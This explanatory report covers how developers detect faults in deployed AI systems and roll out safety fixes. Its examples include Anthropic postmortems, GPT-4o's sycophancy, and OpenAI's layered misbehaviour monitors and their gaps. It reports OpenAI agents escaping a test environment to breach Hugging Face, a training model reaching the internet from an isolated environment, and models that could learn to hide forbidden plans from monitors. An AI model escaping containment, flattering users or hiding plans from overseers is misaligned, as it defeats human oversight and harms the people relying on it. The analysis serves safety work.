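# Rolling out safety fixes to AI systems already in use when their effect is uncertain

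## What can be changed in an AI system after release

Most AI systems in public use change after release. A chatbot or coding assistant usually runs on computers that its developer owns or rents, so the developer can change it overnight without users installing anything. Some changes add features, while others are fixes, or mitigations, which are meant to reduce a harm. A fix can be as small as rewording one instruction or as large as withdrawing the whole model. Developers need fixes because testing before release misses some faults, and they often have to choose one before anybody knows how well it works.

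In a hypothetical case, a general chatbot handles 10 million conversations a day, and in about one in 50,000 of them, or 200 a day, it tells someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine that is dangerous to stop abruptly. A model update introduced the fault, and the developer recognises it five weeks later, when a pharmacist's complaint reaches someone who takes it seriously. This delay between the start of a problem and its recognition is called the detection lag, and about 7,000 of these conversations took place during it. The engineers already have a retrained model that answers correctly on every bad example they have collected, but they have only forty. Nobody can yet tell how it will do in other conversations, and the chatbot keeps giving the dangerous advice about 200 times a day while the engineers find out.

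### The parts of a deployed system

How quickly engineers can fix an AI system after release depends on which part they change. The slowest part to change is the model's weights, the billions of numbers it uses to compute each answer, because changing them requires more training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each major update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, involved a fresh round of training on example answers and then on rewards for better ones. Changing the weights affects every conversation, including the ones that were fine before. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports that training a model to refuse harmful requests changes its surface behaviour but leaves the underlying ability in place. It also warns that repeated patching can produce a model that refuses ordinary medical questions.

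The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation, is much quicker to change because rewriting it requires no training. OpenAI's timeline of one incident allows a rare direct comparison of speeds. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the behaviour was wrong, and changed the system prompt late that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. The prompt change was meant to remove much of the harm quickly, but OpenAI gave no figure for how much it removed.

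Developers can also leave the model unchanged and add a safety classifier, a smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and flags or blocks those it judges harmful. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to build one, and the choice matters when a fix is urgent. An ordinary language model prompted to judge each message is simple to set up, but it adds cost and delay to every request, and people can evade it by splitting a harmful task into steps that look innocent. A classifier with its own training takes longer to build but is cheaper to run. A probe, which reads the model's internal calculations instead of its words, needs the least computing power. Probes generally need retraining for each new version of the model, so a developer who changes the weights to fix one fault may have to rebuild the probe that guards against another.

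When a classifier blocks a request, the system can refuse it or use fallback, which means passing the request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses fallback with its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to the company's help page, classifiers check every request to the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that these changes reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in Anthropic's own testing.

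The remaining controls limit what the model can do or who can use it. A developer can switch off a tool such as web browsing or code execution, cap the number of requests per hour, or suspend accounts. It can also withdraw the model entirely, as Anthropic did within days of launching Fable 5. The US government had learned of a technique for bypassing the model's safeguards, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to restrict access by foreign nationals. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier. By Anthropic's count, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

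The table compares these controls. Speeds marked "est." are rough estimates based on how such controls work; the others come from the cases above.

| Part changed | Speed | Reversibility | Reach | Typical side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, through new training | Weeks (est.) | Good, if the old version is ready to run | Every conversation on the new version | Shifts in unrelated behaviour; needless refusals |
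| Weights, through return to an earlier version | About a day (OpenAI) | Good | Every conversation on the faulty version | Loss of the update's improvements; return of older faults |
| System prompt | Hours (OpenAI) | Very good | The developer's own apps; often not products with their own prompt | Partial effect; changes of tone elsewhere |
| Safety classifier | Hours for a new threshold (est.); two weeks or more for new training (Anthropic) | Very good | All traffic that passes through it | Harmless requests blocked; delay; computing cost |
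| Routing to another model | Hours, once a classifier exists (est.) | Very good | Flagged requests only | Weaker answers |
| Tools and features | Hours (est.) | Good | Everyone who uses the feature | Broken workflows |
| Rate limits | Hours (est.) | Very good | All users or chosen groups | Less harm per hour, same harm per request; delays for heavy users |
| Account access | Minutes to hours (est.) | Good, if users can appeal | Single users or groups | Innocent users locked out; offenders back under new names |
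| Full withdrawal | Same day (Anthropic) | Slow: 19 days for Fable 5 | Everyone on services the developer controls | Loss of every legitimate use |

Changing one of these parts can affect the others. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that their software sometimes dropped the most likely next word on one type of chip, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025, they deployed what they believed was a fix for the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug. Some users then got worse answers (Anthropic, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). These bugs affected quality rather than safety, but a safety fix could also fail, or expose a second fault that an older fix had hidden.

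### Planning for corrections in advance

The idea of preparing such measures as a toolkit, before anything goes wrong, goes back to a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, observed that researchers had written a good deal about assessing models before release and very little about what to do afterwards. They sorted the possible corrections into five kinds:

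- User-based restrictions block particular people or groups, or keep access open only for an approved list.
- Access frequency limits cap the number of prompts, automated calls, end users or applications.
- Capability or feature restrictions include output filters, shorter memory within a conversation, limits on autonomous action, and retraining to remove a dangerous ability.
- Use case restrictions forbid high-stakes applications, narrow the model to one purpose, or cut it off from outside tools.
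- Shutdown runs from removing the model from the market to destroying it, and can include a ban on re-release until an independent review approves it.

The scheme's categories reflect what users lose more than where engineers intervene. It has no entry for the system prompt, which OpenAI changed first in the GPT-4o case. The categories are meant to be combined. For example, a company might cap users' requests but exempt emergency services it had approved beforehand.

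O'Brien and her or his colleagues' categories come with a procedure in four steps, borrowed from computer security.

During preparation, before any incident, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that trigger a response, decides who has authority to act, and agrees with customers on what they will use if the model becomes unavailable. Monitoring means gathering signals from tests, usage, news reports and complaints, and sorting real incidents from false alarms. O'Brien and colleagues divide execution into containment, which stops the harm from spreading, and remediation, which deals with its cause. Recovery covers the decision to restore service, notices to customers, and a review of why nobody caught the problem earlier.

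In the invented case, containment might be a new line in the system prompt that sends questions about stopping medicines to a pharmacist. This would be an interim measure, a quick and usually broad step that limits harm while the developer prepares a better fix. The retrained model would be the remediation. O'Brien and colleagues warn that remediation may take a lot of experimentation, both to confirm that the repair works and to check that it causes no new problems. They leave for future research the question of what a developer should have to show before it restores a model or feature.

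Developers hesitate to use the strongest measures, such as withdrawing a model, because other businesses may depend on it and customers may switch to a competitor. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had come to rely on them. A model that has been part of hospital software or customer service systems for a year is much harder to withdraw.

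Developers have since included much of this in their published frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, refers to a standing incident response plan that covers detection, triage, containment, longer-term solutions and reports to authorities. Practice seems to lag behind these documents. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, still describes incident response as "fragmented and sometimes improvised".

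### Where a fix arrives late or not at all

All of these measures depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download gives up most of that control. It can release a corrected version, but the old copies keep running on other people's machines, and O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions are largely unenforceable there. Theft of the weights has the same effect. Even people who switch to the corrected version can undo the correction, since, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, a few dozen harmful training examples are sometimes enough to reverse a model's safety training. Cloud companies still have some leverage because their large computing clusters host most AI deployments. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help detect a harmful deployment and shut it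 down, but this would do little about a copy on a private computer.

Fixes to closed models can also fail to reach some users. Many businesses use a model through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another, and pin their product to a dated version so that its behaviour does not change without warning. If a fix ships as a new version, these businesses do not get it until they upgrade or the developer retires the old one. In the invented case, a pinned customer's product would keep giving the bad advice after the developer had announced a repair. A classifier that checks traffic to both old and new versions would avoid this.

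Selling a model through other companies' clouds adds some delay to fixes. One bug described in Anthropic's 2025 postmortem sent some requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic started deploying the fix on 4 September and finished by 16 September on its own platform and Google's cloud, and by 18 September on Amazon's. The rollout on Amazon's cloud took only about two days longer than the 12 days on Anthropic's own platform.

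When another company builds a product on a model, the model's developer may not know who the end users are. The product may also have its own instructions for the model, which nobody updates when the model changes. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists outdated safety prompts as one way deployed applications fail, and adds that some incidents require deleting or quarantining memories the system has stored about earlier conversations. Corrections can also break the product. For example, if the developer reduces the length of text a model can take in, prompts over the new limit stop working. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want contracts to permit corrections in advance and developers to contact safety-critical customers first.

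Changing the system also doesn't correct advice it has already given. The people in those 7,000 hypothetical conversations would learn of the mistake only if someone told them.

### Releasing a fix in steps

If the engineers decide to try the retrained model, they can use a staged rollout. For example, they could give it to 1 per cent of users, then 10, then 50, then everyone, and decide at each step whether to continue, stop or reverse. They can also deliberately keep some users on the old version for a time, as a comparison group, to measure the difference. If the new model turns out worse, they can return to the previous version, which is called a rollback.

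They hope to learn the fix's efficacy, which is the share of the harm that it removes in real use. With an efficacy of 60 per cent, the chatbot's 200 dangerous conversations a day would fall to 80. Correct answers on forty collected examples do not establish the fix's efficacy, because those examples may all be similar while the other dangerous conversations are more varied.

Classifiers make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless case that the classifier blocks or flags, and a false negative is a harmful case that it misses. When the harm is rare, even a low false positive rate can block many more harmless cases than harmful ones. If a classifier wrongly blocked one harmless conversation in 1,000, the invented chatbot would block about 10,000 harmless conversations a day to stop at most 200 harmful ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad the harm is and whether a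 narrower restriction would prevent as much of it.

Developers routinely use staged rollouts and comparison groups for new features, where a delay only leaves some users without a convenience for longer. There is also reason to release a fix slowly, since a hasty one can fail unnoticed or do damage of its own, and without a comparison group the developer may struggle to tell. But users who wait three weeks for a fix spend that time exposed to a harm the developer already knew about, probably without being told.

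## Finding a problem late and estimating its size

Users also face a harm before the developer knows about it, and this period can last longer than the wait for a fix. There are six steps from the start of a fault to the end of the harm. Onset is when the fault goes live. The first signal is the earliest trace that somebody could have noticed, such as a complaint or an odd figure on a chart. Recognition comes when someone at the developer treats the signal as a possible fault, and confirmation when engineers establish that the fault is real. The developer then decides what to do, and the fix takes effect once it reaches users. The detection lag ends only at recognition, so it includes any time the developer had a signal but overlooked it.

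In the invented case of the medicines chatbot, about 7,000 bad conversations took place during the five-week detection lag. Suppose the engineers then need two days to confirm the fault, their managers take a day to decide, and a new system prompt takes half a day to reach everyone. Those three and a half days add 700 more bad conversations. Halving the response time would prevent 350 of them, while halving the detection lag would prevent 3,500.

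Even a large company can take a long time to recognise a signal of a problem. In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, escaped from an internal test of hacking skill and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a security monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI on 27 June, and that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. The agents were in a research environment and not in a product, but OpenAI still had its first signal weeks before it recognised the problem.

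### What each channel picks up

Complaints reveal faults that users notice and care enough to report. They take little effort to collect and often include an example that engineers can try to reproduce. But someone who believes a wrong answer has no reason to complain about it, so complaints are a poor way to find bad medical advice. OpenAI has described using its models to search conversations for subtle signs in users' reactions that an answer failed them, even when the users were unaware of it. This still depends on some reaction, and a user who thanks the chatbot and leaves provides little evidence of a problem.

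Random sampling means picking conversations by chance and grading them, whether or not anybody complained. It is the most direct way to estimate prevalence, the share of conversations in which a problem occurs. But graders count only what they know to look for. If nobody has thought of medicines that are dangerous to stop, a grader may mark bad answers about them as polite and helpful. A developer that keeps its samples can grade them again once it knows about the fault, to work out when the fault began and whether it has grown. Privacy rules may limit how long the developer can keep the samples and who can read them.

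Automated monitors can read all the traffic, so they can catch an event that happens once in a million conversations. They work best on patterns their designers anticipated, and they raise false alarms that people have to check. Outside researchers deliberately try to break the system, so they find problems that monitors and ordinary users miss. Anthropic, for example, invites security researchers to submit possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting security flaws. A researcher's report can establish that a failure is possible and how bad it could be, but it gives little evidence of how often the failure happens in ordinary use.

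Journalists, courts and authorities usually hear about a fault after it has hurt someone or a specialist has warned about it. Business Today has reported a lawsuit against OpenAI alleging that ChatGPT advised an Amazon engineer to stop taking seizure medication. This real allegation is similar to the invented case. One such case justifies an urgent search for others, but it isn't enough to estimate how many there are. Authorities can also force a decision before the developer has finished investigating, as the US government did with Fable 5.

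### Counting complaints and sampling conversations

A second invented example shows how much the detection lag depends on the channel. A chatbot handles 2 million conversations a day, and a new fault spoils 1 in 2,000 of them, or 1,000 a day. One in 500 affected users complains, which adds 2 complaints a day to the 50 the company already receives.

Two extra complaints are invisible on any single day, because an average of 50 varies by about 7 in either direction by chance alone. The excess only stands out once it has accumulated. If ordinary complaints average b a day and the fault adds s a day, then after n days the fault has added s × n complaints. Random variation over the same period has a standard deviation, or typical distance from the average, of about √(b × n), provided that complaints arrive independently. A common rule is to investigate when the excess reaches three standard deviations:

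s × n = 3 × √(b × n), so n = 9b / s²

With b = 50 and s = 2, this gives about 112 days. By then the fault has affected 112,000 conversations. The real delay could easily be longer, since complaint numbers also vary with weekdays, outages and product launches.

The wait is inversely proportional to the square of s, so it depends heavily on how many affected users complain. If twice as many did, the wait would fall from 112 days to 28. Sorting complaints by subject helps even more. If only 2 of the 50 ordinary complaints a day concerned the subject of the fault, b would be 2 and the excess would stand out in four or five days. But sorting also produces more false alarms. Chance alone pushes a count past the threshold of three standard deviations in roughly one check in 740, so a team that watches 200 subjects would get a false alarm about every four rounds of checks, and more often where the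 counts are small.

Random sampling finds the same fault on the first day. If the company grades 20,000 random conversations a day, or 1 per cent of its traffic, it should find about 10 bad ones, assuming the grader makes no mistakes. On most days the count would fall between 4 and 16, which implies roughly 400 to 1,600 bad conversations a day across all traffic. After a week the company would have about 70 cases and could narrow the range to roughly 770 to 1,230 a day. Real graders make mistakes, and one that wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 1,000 would add about 20 false cases a day to the 10 real ones.

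Sampling works less well for rarer faults. The dangerous medication advice occurred in only 1 of 50,000 conversations, so grading the same 20,000 conversations a day would find about two cases every five days. The company could find more by sampling where the fault is likely to occur. Suppose that 100,000 of that chatbot's 10 million daily conversations mention medicines, and that all 200 bad ones are among them. Grading 20,000 from this smaller pool would find about 40 cases a day. But someone has to suspect first that the fault involves medicines, and the search has to recognise conversations in which the user gives only a brand name or misspells it.

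### Two postmortems from Anthropic

Anthropic has published two detailed accounts of finding faults late. Both concern answer quality, not safety, so they are indirect evidence about safety fixes. They are still useful because they give dates for each stage, which companies rarely do, and because the same checks could miss a safety fault.

The first covers August and September 2025, when three bugs in the systems that run the company's Claude models overlapped. From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could take in much longer texts. Anthropic puts the initial share at 0.8 per cent. On 29 August, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic between servers unexpectedly sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests.

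A second bug, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to words that should have been unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply, and others got obvious errors in computer code. The third was the bug that an old workaround had been hiding. With this bug, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed it in one model, Haiku 3.5, and later saw complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same cause. It never managed to reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

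Users started to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish these reports from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when they had become more frequent and persistent. The misrouted requests therefore went undetected for about three weeks, although users were reporting problems for most of that time. Negative reports jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected the jump with that day's traffic change, which seemed unremarkable.

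Anthropic had been running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. It gives several reasons why these measures were not enough. Its evaluations were noisy and did not capture what users were complaining about, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Releasing to a small group first cannot catch a fault that the evaluations miss. Privacy controls limited access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so engineers often lacked the examples they needed. The bugs also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and together they looked like random deterioration.

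The fault in this postmortem also looks larger or smaller depending on whether it is counted in requests or users. The routing bug affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first and 16 per cent at its peak, but about 30 per cent of the active users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even at a rate of 0.8 per cent, someone who sends 40 requests has a 27 per cent chance of at least one failure if failures are independent. The actual failures were not independent, because a user whose request reached a wrong server was likely to return to it with the next one, so some people were affected much more than the average suggests. On Amazon's cloud the misrouted share never exceeded 0.18 per cent, and a developer looking only there might have dismissed the problem.

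The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, covers March and April 2026. This time the causes were three product changes, each meant as an improvement. On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. In its own tests, Anthropic had found that lower effort made answers slightly less intelligent but waits much shorter. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

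On 26 March, Anthropic released a change intended to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for an hour. The change was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its earlier steps, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices. Some also reported reaching their usage limits too quickly, which Anthropic now attributes to the same bug. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce internally, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

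The last change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added a system prompt instruction limiting the length of Claude's answers. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each, using a broader set of tests than before. One of those tests showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

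| Fault | Start | End | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 Aug 2025 | 16 to 18 Sept 2025 | 42 to 44 |
| Stray characters and code errors | 25 Aug 2025 | 2 Sept 2025 | 8 |
| Likeliest words dropped | 25 or 26 Aug 2025 | 4 to 12 Sept 2025 | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 Mar 2026 | 7 Apr 2026 | 34 |
| Earlier reasoning deleted | 26 Mar 2026 | 10 Apr 2026 | 15 |
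| Limit on answer length | 16 Apr 2026 | 20 Apr 2026 | 4 |

The dates in the table are Anthropic's, and the day counts are calculated from them. In 2026 the changes affected different users at different times, which again looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Two of them overlapped for 12 days, and then for six days in April none was in force. The complaints would not have matched the schedule of any one of the three changes. Anthropic had begun investigating in early March, so the main delay this time was between recognizing the problem and confirming it.

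After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous checks on its live systems. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and related products, while the underlying service worked normally, so better checks on the servers would probably not have caught them. The company has since said more of its staff will use the public version of Claude Code and that it will run a broad set of tests for each model whenever it changes the system prompt.

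### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI has tried to shorten the lag with automated monitoring. An earlier system reviewed coding agents' sessions after they had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (March 2026). OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, which it thought were the riskiest. It had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for the evaluation in which agents broke into Hugging Face.

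OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a broader system. Probes check the model at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, even without proof of harm, unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

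The alert target covers only part of the detection lag because it is measured from when the monitors flag something, not from when the behaviour begins. There is no deadline for behaviour the monitors never flag.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers (the computing power used to run the models). The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that the company did not say what share of its total computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost. A spokesperson said the cost came from internal research and customers would not pay for it. A developer that monitored every conversation in a consumer chatbot this closely would have to find the money elsewhere, or rely more on first checks that use less compute.

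By late October, when OpenAI published *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the system had four layers, from quick probes to an automated investigation that compares an agent's transcript with network records. A random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes do not flag also goes to the next layer, which gives OpenAI some chance of learning what the probes miss. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the most advanced training runs and internal coding traffic skip the probes and go straight to a reviewing model.

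Staff availability still limits how quickly OpenAI can respond to alerts. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language account of the October post, reports that false alarms prevent the company from paging staff around the clock for every alert. Only alerts from the most advanced training runs can page someone at night. Other alerts wait for working hours, and OpenAI has turned off paging for internal coding traffic. It was still building an automatic pause that would trigger if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. A version of the system also monitors some external use of OpenAI's most capable models. It can pause a conversation but does not routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers.

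To test the expanded system, OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident with the new monitors running. The monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's view that this would have given staff time to intervene. Nobody has published an independent check of the replay.

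A replay of this kind can show that the monitors react to one known pattern, and how quickly. A system that missed the incident it was rebuilt to catch would be inadequate, and engineers can repeat the test after each later change to check that the monitors still react. The replay cannot measure how often they would detect new incidents, because the engineers knew what had happened when they improved the monitors, and the recorded agents could not change their behaviour in response to them. A replay of the incident alone also cannot measure how often the monitors would raise false alarms during ordinary work. Nor can it show that a tired engineer would have acted on the alert, and the breach happened even though OpenAI had received an alert on 27 June.

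An incident in September provides somewhat better evidence, because it was live. During a training run, a model used a misconfiguration to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its most advanced reinforcement learning, or training by reward, and The Tribune reports that the pause lasted 11 days. But this is one success, reported by the company, and nobody can count the escapes the monitors missed. According to Diario TI, OpenAI has not published detection rates. Diario TI also reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found gaps in the coverage of an earlier version, and that OpenAI says it has fixed most of them.

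OpenAI also leaves a model's reward unchanged when a training sample sets off the monitors, so that the monitors remain useful as evidence. If it penalised the model whenever the monitors caught it planning something forbidden, the model could learn to hide the plan instead of abandoning it. Alerts would then fall, and the company might mistake this for a successful fix.

### Rating how serious a failure is

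The size of a problem depends on how much harm each case does as well as on the number of cases. Giving 1,000 people a day the wrong film recommendation matters less than wrongly telling 200 to stop taking a medicine. For jailbreaks, the count can be almost irrelevant, because a single capable attacker may do great damage with a technique that nobody else has used.

In mid-2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It has four criteria:

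- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack for which the same technique works.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The total score corresponds to a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise. They can do so, for example, when no fix is likely soon, so uncertainty about the remedy can affect the rating.

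A jailbreak's severity rating also depends on the date. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have rated as serious in December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. Today the same behaviour would rate CJS-0 because every security scanner detects the flaw.

A shared scale would make it easier for developers and governments to discuss a reported jailbreak. The developer often has the best information about what its model can do, but it also has an interest in a low score, since a high one may lead to a costly restriction or a government order. The rule against lowering the floor offers limited protection if the developer chooses the scores that set the floor. Scoring capability gain requires judging what rival models and existing tools can do, and a score of zero ends the assessment. A technique that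 a trusted researcher keeps confidential can also score zero for discoverability. That is reasonable if nobody else has found it, but the developer can rarely be sure of that, and the rule gives the developer a reason to keep the report quiet.

The draft also covers only cyberattacks, so a developer could not use it to rate dangerous medical advice, where the person at risk is the user and there may be no attacker. For either kind of failure, the researcher who reported it and an independent expert could each score it before seeing the developer's score. Large differences among the three scores would show where the criteria are vague or where the developer has been lenient with itself.

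## Choosing the first response before the facts are clear

Scoring a failure takes time, and users remain exposed to it while the reviewers work. The developer often has to choose a first response with only one credible report and a guess at the scale. It has roughly five options. For the medicines chatbot, they would be:

- Leave it running and watch. The engineers collect more examples and set a date for a decision. Nobody loses any of the service, but if the report is right, another 200 conversations a day contain the dangerous advice.
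- Edit the instructions. A new line in the system prompt sends questions about stopping medicines to a pharmacist. It takes effect within hours, but the model may not follow it every time.
- Restrict a feature. The chatbot declines to discuss medicines at all, which affects about 100,000 conversations a day, nearly all of them harmless.
- Roll back. The chatbot returns to the model that ran before the update, and everyone loses whatever the update improved.
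- Suspend. All 10 million daily conversations stop.

Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends containing the harm before investigating its cause. An investigation of an AI system may narrow down the contributing factors without finding one defect that explains the harm, so a team that waited for the cause could wait indefinitely. But many reports turn out to be wrong or trivial, and a developer that restricted its product after each one would greatly harm its users.

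### Weighing the harm against the cost of acting

A simple rule helps with this choice. Let p be the probability that the report is real and serious, H the harm per day if it is, and C the daily cost of the measure to everyone it affects. The developer should act now if

p × H > C

The harm if the report is true (H) and the loss the measure causes (C) have to be in the same units, which is hard in practice because one may be injuries and the other lost working hours. In an invented example, the developer gives the report a 0.2 probability of being true and puts H at 500 units a day and C at 60. The expected harm is 0.2 × 500 = 100 units a day, which is more than 60, so the developer should act even though the report is probably false. It should act at any probability above 60/500, or 12 per cent.

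The engineers then spend two days trying to reproduce the fault. They believe their tests would find it four times out of five if it existed, and would never find it if it didn't. The tests find nothing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the probability falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 0.05

The expected harm is now about 25 units a day, so the developer should lift the restriction but keep monitoring, because there is still a 1 in 20 chance that the fault is real. The two days of restriction did 120 units of harm and prevented an expected 200, so imposing it was reasonable even though the report was probably false.

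This calculation assumes that the measure removes all the harm. If it removes only part, the developer has to multiply p × H by the measure's efficacy. The developer can then compare several measures by subtracting the cost of each from the harm it is expected to prevent. The table shows this comparison with invented figures and the same harm of 500 units a day.

| Measure | Efficacy | Daily cost | Net benefit per day at p = 0.2 | Net benefit per day at p = 0.6 |
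|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit the instructions | 50% | 5 | 45 | 145 |
| Restrict a feature | 100% | 60 | 40 | 240 |
| Roll back | 90% | 80 | 10 | 190 |
| Suspend | 100% | 400 | −300 | −100 |

The partial edit is slightly better than the full restriction at a probability of 0.2, but the restriction is better above 0.22. A developer could therefore start with the edit and move to the restriction if the first tests support the report. In practice, the figures in the efficacy column would also be guesses, because nobody has tried the measures on this fault yet.

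### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats harm and loss of service as interchangeable, although some harms are permanent. Someone who has a seizure after stopping a medicine may never recover fully, whereas a user who loses a chatbot for three days can then go back to it. The developer could count irreversible harm at, say, three times its ordinary weight. H would then be 1,500 and the threshold would fall from 12 per cent to 4, so the restriction in the example would stay in place even after the tests found nothing. But very large values of H make the rule unreliable, because the result can then depend on probabilities too small for anyone to check. For example, a 1 in 10,000 chance of a million units of harm a day also comes to 100 units.

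Each time a developer imposes or lifts a restriction, engineers have to make the change, customers have to adapt, and new faults can appear. If the total burden of imposing and lifting the restriction were 150 units, its net benefit of 40 a day would take almost four days to make up for that. Waiting may therefore be better when the engineers expect a clear answer tomorrow. The developer also needs to avoid turning a measure on and off as its estimate moves around the threshold, so it could impose the measure when the estimate is above 15 per cent and lift it only when the estimate falls below 8 per cent.

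Only the harm that the measure would prevent should count. If attackers could do 80 per cent of the damage with other tools, H falls from 500 to 100, the expected harm falls to 20, and the developer should leave the system running. One objection is that every developer could use its competitors' tools as a reason not to act, and none would ever restrict anything. The argument is also weaker for bad medical advice, because a user who trusts the chatbot's wrong answer would have no reason to seek out the same mistake elsewhere.

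An average loss to users of 60 units can also be spread very unevenly. Most people may barely notice a suspension, while a clinic that has built its appointment system on the model has to stop work, which could endanger its patients. The developer should estimate its own lost revenue separately, or it may overstate the loss to users.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had some warning of GPT-4o's sycophancy before releasing the update. The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One change rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

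Results looked good both on prepared questions and in A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared it with the old one. These users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and it chose to release it.

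The favourable A/B tests were weak evidence about whether the new model was sycophantic. People often like flattery, so users might have preferred the model either way, and perhaps more if it was sycophantic. A result that is about equally likely in both cases should hardly change the estimate of p, so OpenAI should have taken the testers' unease almost as seriously as before. Delay would also have done little harm, because users would have kept the model they already had. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to let such concerns block a release even when A/B tests look good.

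The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI spent the next two days watching usage, feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday it had concluded that the model's behaviour fell short of its expectations. Engineers changed the system prompt late that night and began a rollback on Monday that took around 24 hours.

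OpenAI edited the prompt even though it was about to replace the model, because the edit could reduce the harm while the slower rollback was under way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the update did 500 units of harm a day, the edit immediately halved that, and the rollback finished 36 hours later. Users would have suffered 750 units of harm in those 36 hours without the edit, compared with 375 with it.

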